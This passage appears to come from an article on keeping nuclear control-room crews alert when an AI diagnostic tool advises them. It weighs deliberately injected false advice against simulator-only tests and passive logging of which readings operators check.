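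Bye goes further with what he calls a "wild idea" for control rooms, though he admits it may be too wild. A language model would deliberately give operators good and bad advice in random order, which would force them to stay active instead of passively monitoring the system. The operators would have a reason to check the advice, but the tool would become less useful. If it had to choose between two diagnoses and was wrong half the time, its advice would be no better than a coin toss.

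False advice is also more dangerous in a live plant than a fictional gun is at an airport. The screener examines the real bag after reporting the gun, and missing the gun lets nothing dangerous onto an aircraft. A crew that believes a false diagnosis could change the state of a reactor before testers can intervene. Even a crew that catches the error loses time it might need for a real fault.

The tests could also lead crews to mistake real errors for planted ones. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and testers add errors to another 3%. About 97% of the wrong outputs that crews see would then be tests. An operator who noticed a strange diagnosis might reasonably assume that testers had planted it, and might start to assume the same about genuine warnings. Buser and colleagues mention a similar problem at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates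 that it contains no projected item.

For a tool that advises operators in real time, injecting errors only in the simulator is safer. Crews already train there regularly, and instructors can add an injected error to some sessions without announcing which ones. Catch rates will probably be higher than at work, as in any simulator test, and there will be few results. If six crews each faced one injected error every three months, the plant would get 24 results a year. With a catch rate near 80%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points, small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

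The plant can look for a slow decline in checking without giving anyone false advice. During normal operation, the control-room computers can record which readings a crew opens before it accepts the tool's diagnosis. If crews used to open the condenser-gas page nine times out of ten and now open it only half the time, the plant has a good reason to bring the next simulator test forward. Managers shouldn't turn this figure into a target, because operators could meet it by opening the page without reading it.
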